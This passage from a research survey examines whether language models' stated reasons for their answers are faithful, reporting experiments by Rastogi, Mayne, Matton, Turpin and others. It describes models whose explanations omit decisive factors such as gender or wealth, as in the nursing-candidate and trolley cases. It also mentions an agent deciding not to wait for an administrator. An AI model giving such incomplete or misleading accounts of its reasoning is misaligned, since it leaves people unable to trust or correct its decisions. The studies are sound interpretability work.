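Rastogi adapted the sentence about 2010 from another film's profile, so it was not true of *The Hole in the Wall*. This doesn't invalidate the test, because the model's only stated objection was that the profile left the information out. Adding the irrelevant sentence tests whether any addition would have had the same effect, and editing *The Subterraneans* tests whether it matters where the addition goes.

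In this case the stated reason did affect the choice. It was still a poor reason, because *The Hole in the Wall* was not one of the two films in the question, so its director's death was irrelevant.

### What changed the models' choices

Rastogi repeated the procedure for 1,264 rejections. For each pair of edits, the table gives the number of cases in which only one edit led the model to choose the edited candidate. "25 to 7" means that only the first edit did so in 25 cases and only the second in 7. The main models were Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The p-values are adjusted for Rastogi's twelve comparisons, some of which could look significant by chance.

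| Edits compared | Main models, four options | Three other models, four options | Main models, six options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing fact or irrelevant sentence, at the rejected candidate | 25 to 7 (p = 0.021) | 10 to 6 (p = 1.0) | 32 to 15 (p = 0.149) |
| Missing fact or irrelevant sentence, at an unmentioned candidate | 17 to 6 (p = 0.243) | 13 to 4 (p = 0.245) | 22 to 5 (p = 0.017) |
| Missing fact, at the rejected or the unmentioned candidate | 34 to 18 (p = 0.243) | 15 to 18 (p = 1.0) | 51 to 25 (p = 0.035) |
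| Irrelevant sentence, at the rejected or the unmentioned candidate | 19 to 9 (p = 0.349) | 11 to 9 (p = 1.0) | 36 to 9 (p = 0.0008) |

The best evidence that stated reasons matter is that supplying the missing fact had more effect than adding an irrelevant sentence about Chilean football in 25 cases, and less in 7. The odds ratio is 3.57 (95 per cent interval 1.54 to 8.26), and the result remained significant when Rastogi left out any one of the three models. But in the other 350 or so cases, the missing fact had no more effect than the irrelevant sentence. Those cases don't prove that the stated reasons were false, because a candidate can have several flaws, and correcting one may not make it the best option.

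Rastogi designed the experiment mainly to see what happens when an unmentioned candidate that also lacks the fact gains it. A model that uses the fact as a general criterion should become more likely to choose that candidate too. With four options, the result was 17 to 6, which was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. With six options, the result remained significant after correction, but it depended on Mistral alone.

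Neither effect of the missing fact was statistically significant in the three other models, all derived from Qwen. The differences were in the same direction, but the samples were too small to show whether the effects were absent or just undetected. A further check on Phi-3.5-mini and Granite 3.0 8B found the effect in the probabilities the models gave to the candidates, but not reliably in their choices.

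The strongest result was that, with six options, adding an irrelevant sentence to the rejected candidate's description changed the choice far more often than adding one to the unmentioned candidate's. The model had no access to its earlier complaint, so the complaint cannot explain the difference. A more likely explanation is that the rejected candidate is usually the runner-up. Before any edit, the models gave it an average probability of 14 per cent, compared with 6 per cent for the unmentioned candidate, so a smaller disturbance could push it into first place. Rastogi tried to test this explanation by looking at cases where the two probabilities started close together, but there were too few to settle it. A tester who only supplied the missing fact and saw the model switch could easily attribute the switch to the stated reason, when any added sentence would have had the same effect.

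The irrelevant sentences also read less naturally than the relevant ones. In the third of cases where the two were most alike in fluency, the odds ratio fell from 3.57 to 2.00 and was no longer statistically significant. Some switching may also be a sensible use of new evidence, because adding a date of death can change the right answer to a question about who died later. However, with four options the effect was larger on other questions (5.33) than on these (2.25).

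In about 32 per cent of the specific complaints, the model said a profile lacked a fact that was in it. A model that misread the profile might still have acted on its mistake, so a false complaint can still be the real reason for the choice. But the models may also have made many complaints only because Rastogi asked for them. In a pilot, they gave a reason of this kind for 72.5 per cent of questions when asked and 20.8 per cent when not asked, and their accuracy was the same either way.

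Small details of method can also change the conclusions of a study like this. The software that read the models' answers initially recorded an option the model had just rejected as its choice in 17.1 per cent of the responses Rastogi could check. Uncorrected, this error would have produced six significant comparisons instead of four.

Rastogi, a single independent author, used one dataset and models of at most 14 billion parameters. Rastogi concludes that nobody yet knows whether the stated reasons caused the original decisions.

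### Asking for the smallest change

A tester can also ask the model what change would have reversed its answer. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that judges a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135 to be at high risk of heart disease. When a doctor asks what would have to be different, the model replies that it would have predicted low risk if the pressure had been 110.

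This explanation is valid if the model predicts low risk at 110 in a fresh context. It is minimal if no smaller change would have produced that prediction.

To measure minimality, the researchers had to know exactly where each model's answers changed. They therefore used three simple prediction tasks, on incomes, house prices and heart disease, with two to four features each. They ran seven models on every possible combination of the features, between 1,600 and 1,936 per task. They then asked for an edit x′ that would reverse the answer to each input x, and calculated

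excess distance = d(x, x′) − d(x, x*),

where x* is the nearest input that would have reversed the answer. The distance d is 1 between opposite extremes of the dataset. If the nearest reversal is 0.05 away and the model proposes an edit of 0.47, the excess is 0.42.

When asked for any change that would reverse the answer, OpenAI's o3 succeeded every time. But the changes were larger than necessary, with an average excess of 0.16 for incomes, 0.42 for house prices and 0.50 for heart disease. To turn a cheaper house into one worth over $1.5 million, it proposed the largest house in the dataset (four floors, five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet) 46 per cent of the time, which shows the user only that the model thinks big houses are expensive.

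When the researchers asked for the smallest change, the models usually changed too little. On the income task, the average share of valid edits fell from 97 to 36 per cent. The valid edits were close to minimal, but mostly because the original inputs were already near the boundary. No model found the exact smallest change for more than 32 per cent of the inputs in any task.

The two aims, changing the model's answer and keeping the edit small, conflict because a model can meet either one without knowing where its answer would change. An extreme edit will almost always change the answer, and a tiny edit meets the second aim even if the answer stays the same. To find the smallest edit that changes its answer, a model must be able to predict its own answers.

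Mayne, Kearns and colleagues looked for simpler explanations of the failures. When they reworded the income task in 50 ways for Llama 3.3 70B, 91.4 per cent of its failed edits failed under every wording, so unstable behaviour was not the main cause. Because o3 always correctly picked the closest of four inputs, trouble with the distance measure can't explain its errors.

The models did not seem to be trying to predict their own answers. In 30 records of reasoning from a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, the researchers found no explicit attempt to work out what the model itself would answer. It often wrote as if another model were making the prediction. The researchers then gave it a six-step plan that included forecasting its own answer to each edit it considered. It followed the plan, but its forecasts were often wrong. The share of valid edits rose only from 21.44 to 23.34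 per cent, and the average excess also rose, from 0.025 to 0.033.

A model's explanations can look better without being more accurate. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) had ten Llama and Qwen models edit film reviews, and pairs of sentences from a test of logical inference, so that the models' own answers would change. Larger models succeeded far more often. On film reviews, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters succeeded 4 per cent of the time, while one with 70 billion succeeded 89 per cent.

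In one version, the models first had to list the words that had caused their answer and then edit only those. For Qwen2.5 32B on film reviews, the share of edits that fell on passages people had marked as important rose from 42.5 to 60.2 per cent, and the edited text stayed closer to the original. But the edits reversed the model's answer in 82.4 per cent of cases, down from 92.0. A reader would probably find the new explanations more convincing, although they described the model's behaviour less well. As with the edits Zeng and colleagues asked for, high success rates are also weak evidence of self-knowledge, because some edits would reverse the answer of almost any model.

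### The reasons a model leaves out

A model may also give reasons that did play a part and leave out the one that mattered most. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues added weak evidence that could favour either of two people to ambiguous questions designed to reveal social bias. The models sometimes made a biased choice and used the weak evidence to justify it.

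Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, asked GPT-3.5 to choose between two candidates for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman. It preferred the woman in 74 per cent of 100 runs. When the researchers swapped only the candidates' genders, it preferred the other candidate, now the woman, 70 per cent of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and character but never gender, so a rejected applicant who asked why would have received a reasonable answer that omitted a decisive fact.

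Matton and colleagues look for such omissions systematically. They use another language model to remove or alter each fact in a question, then measure how much the tested model's answers change, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. They also measure how often the tested model's explanations cite that fact as an influence. The faithfulness score is the correlation between these two measurements, so it is high when a model mostly cites the facts that affect its answers.

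The table shows the results for two questions that the researchers present as case studies.

| Model and question | Fact | Effect on the answer | Explanations citing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, which of two volunteers is incompetent | The men's wealth | 0.64 | 0% |
| | The tasks they were doing | 0.03 | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, how to treat a patient | Her mental state on arrival | 0.32 | 0% |
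| | Her vital signs on arrival | 0.07 | 100% |
| | Her refusal of further treatment | 0.10 | 96% |

In the question about volunteers, a rich man and a low-income man help at a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with the measurements, and the rich man double-checks the oven temperature. The models could name either man as "generally incompetent" or answer that it was impossible to tell, and they nearly always gave the last answer. GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 explained that the men's actions were ambiguous.

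When the researchers removed the men's wealth from the question, both GPT models often named the man asking for help. His behaviour was as ambiguous as before, so the ambiguity the models had cited can't have been their whole reason for rejecting that option earlier, even though declining to name either man was sensible. Matton and colleagues think the mention of social status triggered the models' safety training, which steers them away from potentially harmful answers.

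On 30 questions about social bias, the average scores were 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.56 for GPT-4o. On 30 medical questions, they were 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34. With so few questions, the uncertainty is too large to rank the models, but the positive scores suggest that explanations tend to mention what influences the answer. The method relies on GPT-4o to edit the questions, and GPT-4o sometimes made mistakes. It also works poorly when facts tend to occur together.

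### Do explanations help an observer?

Testers can hide a cue in the prompt that pushes a model towards an answer, then check whether the model's stated reasons include the cue. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues extended this kind of test to models that reason at length before answering. Mayne, Kang and colleagues argue in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) that such tests become less useful as models improve, because newer models follow the cues less often, leaving fewer cases in which to check their stated reasons.

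They instead measure whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do next. The observer, another language model, sees a question, the model's answer and a similar question, and predicts the answer to the similar one. It does this once with the model's explanation of its original answer and once without. If the observer's accuracy is A₁ with the explanation and A₀ without it, then

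normalised gain = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀).

If accuracy rises from 80 to 86 per cent, the explanation has removed 6 of the 20 percentage points of error, a gain of 0.06/0.20 = 30 per cent. A gain of zero means that the explanation did not help, and a negative gain means that it lowered accuracy.

The study covered 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, and 7,000 pairs of questions. Most questions described a person and asked for a yes-or-no prediction, such as whether the person would leave their job. One of the seven datasets consisted of moral dilemmas. The two questions in a pair differed in at most two features, and the researchers took the similar questions from the same datasets instead of inventing them. Five smaller models served as observers.

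Explanations improved predictions for every model, with gains of 11 to 37 per cent. Raw accuracy rose by 4 to 11 percentage points. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, also found that explanations improved predictions in a separate study with human participants as well as language models, although the size of the benefit depended on how they constructed the related questions.

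An explanation might help predict a model's behaviour only because it describes how any sensible model would weigh the facts. To test this, Mayne, Kang and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The gain in prediction fell in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 models, it fell from 35.9 per cent with their own explanations to 31.7 per cent with those of other models.

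Mayne, Kang and colleagues conclude that the models have privileged access to knowledge about themselves. But in the same results, another model's explanation provided about nine tenths of the benefit. Part of the remaining tenth may come from reasoning that only the model itself could see, though the Gemma 3 models, which don't reason before answering, also had a small advantage. The replacement explanations always came from models in other families, so the experiment doesn't test Song and colleagues' objection that a closely related model might do equally well.

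### Right on average and wrong about one rejection

Explanations can help on average and still do harm in some cases. Suppose an observer correctly predicts 80 of 100 answers without explanations. With them, the observer corrects 12 of the 20 mistakes but makes 5 new ones, for a total of 87 correct. The gain is 7 of a possible 20, or 35 per cent, which is close to the best in the study. But the average doesn't identify the five cases in which the observer would have done better to ignore the explanation.

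Mayne, Kang and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if it leads all five observers to the wrong prediction. This happened in about 15 per cent of cases for the smallest model and in 6 to 9 per cent for the larger proprietary ones they list. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue and kill four men or making it swerve and kill four women. It let the car continue and explained that, with equal numbers on both sides, it would avoid taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it made the car swerve and kill the men. This suggests that gender affected the choice, since the model's stated reason for rejecting the swerve applied equally to both cases. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on this question.

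An explanation can help an observer predict most of a model's choices and still mislead them about the choice they want to understand. GPT-3.5's account of the nursing candidates might help an observer predict its choice between people with different skills, since the model may well take skills into account. But it would mislead an observer trying to predict what the model would do if only the genders changed. Mayne, Kang and colleagues drew their related questions from ordinary data, which suits a test of general usefulness. To test the stated reason for a particular rejection, researchers need to change the fact that the model named, as Rastogi did, and also the facts that it might have left out.

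The benefit also varies widely by subject, with an average gain of 42.8 per cent for predictions about diabetes and 6.0 per cent for moral dilemmas. For some combinations of model and dataset, the explanations gave no detectable help. In the task of predicting incomes, misleading explanations were most strongly associated with changes in education and occupation, not race or sex. Mayne, Kang and colleagues take this as a sign that models mostly struggle to describe how they weigh relevant facts, rather than trying to hide a bias. That doesn't contradict the omissions that Matton and colleagues found, since they chose questions designed to bring out social bias. Sun (2026) similarly argues in a doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, that no single measure is sufficient for every task and application.

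Rastogi's control would also improve the test of the maintenance agent's claim that it decided against waiting because the administrator rarely replies at night. The tester could change the reply rate in the agent's records in some runs and add an equally long but irrelevant entry about the administrator in others. If the agent waits more often after the first change than after the second, its stated reason probably has some influence on its choice.

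Software can also search for causes that a model did not mention. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built a system that detects unexpected behaviour, proposes causes and tests each one by editing the prompt. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed a short program in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the system renamed the program's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". The familiar names had apparently misled the model about what the program did. Training models on the results of such experiments did not reliably improve their own explanations. Those explanations helped weaker observers but misled stronger ones with specific claims that were often false. An investigation by the system costs one or two dollars, and its conclusions may be incomplete because it can test only the causes it proposes.
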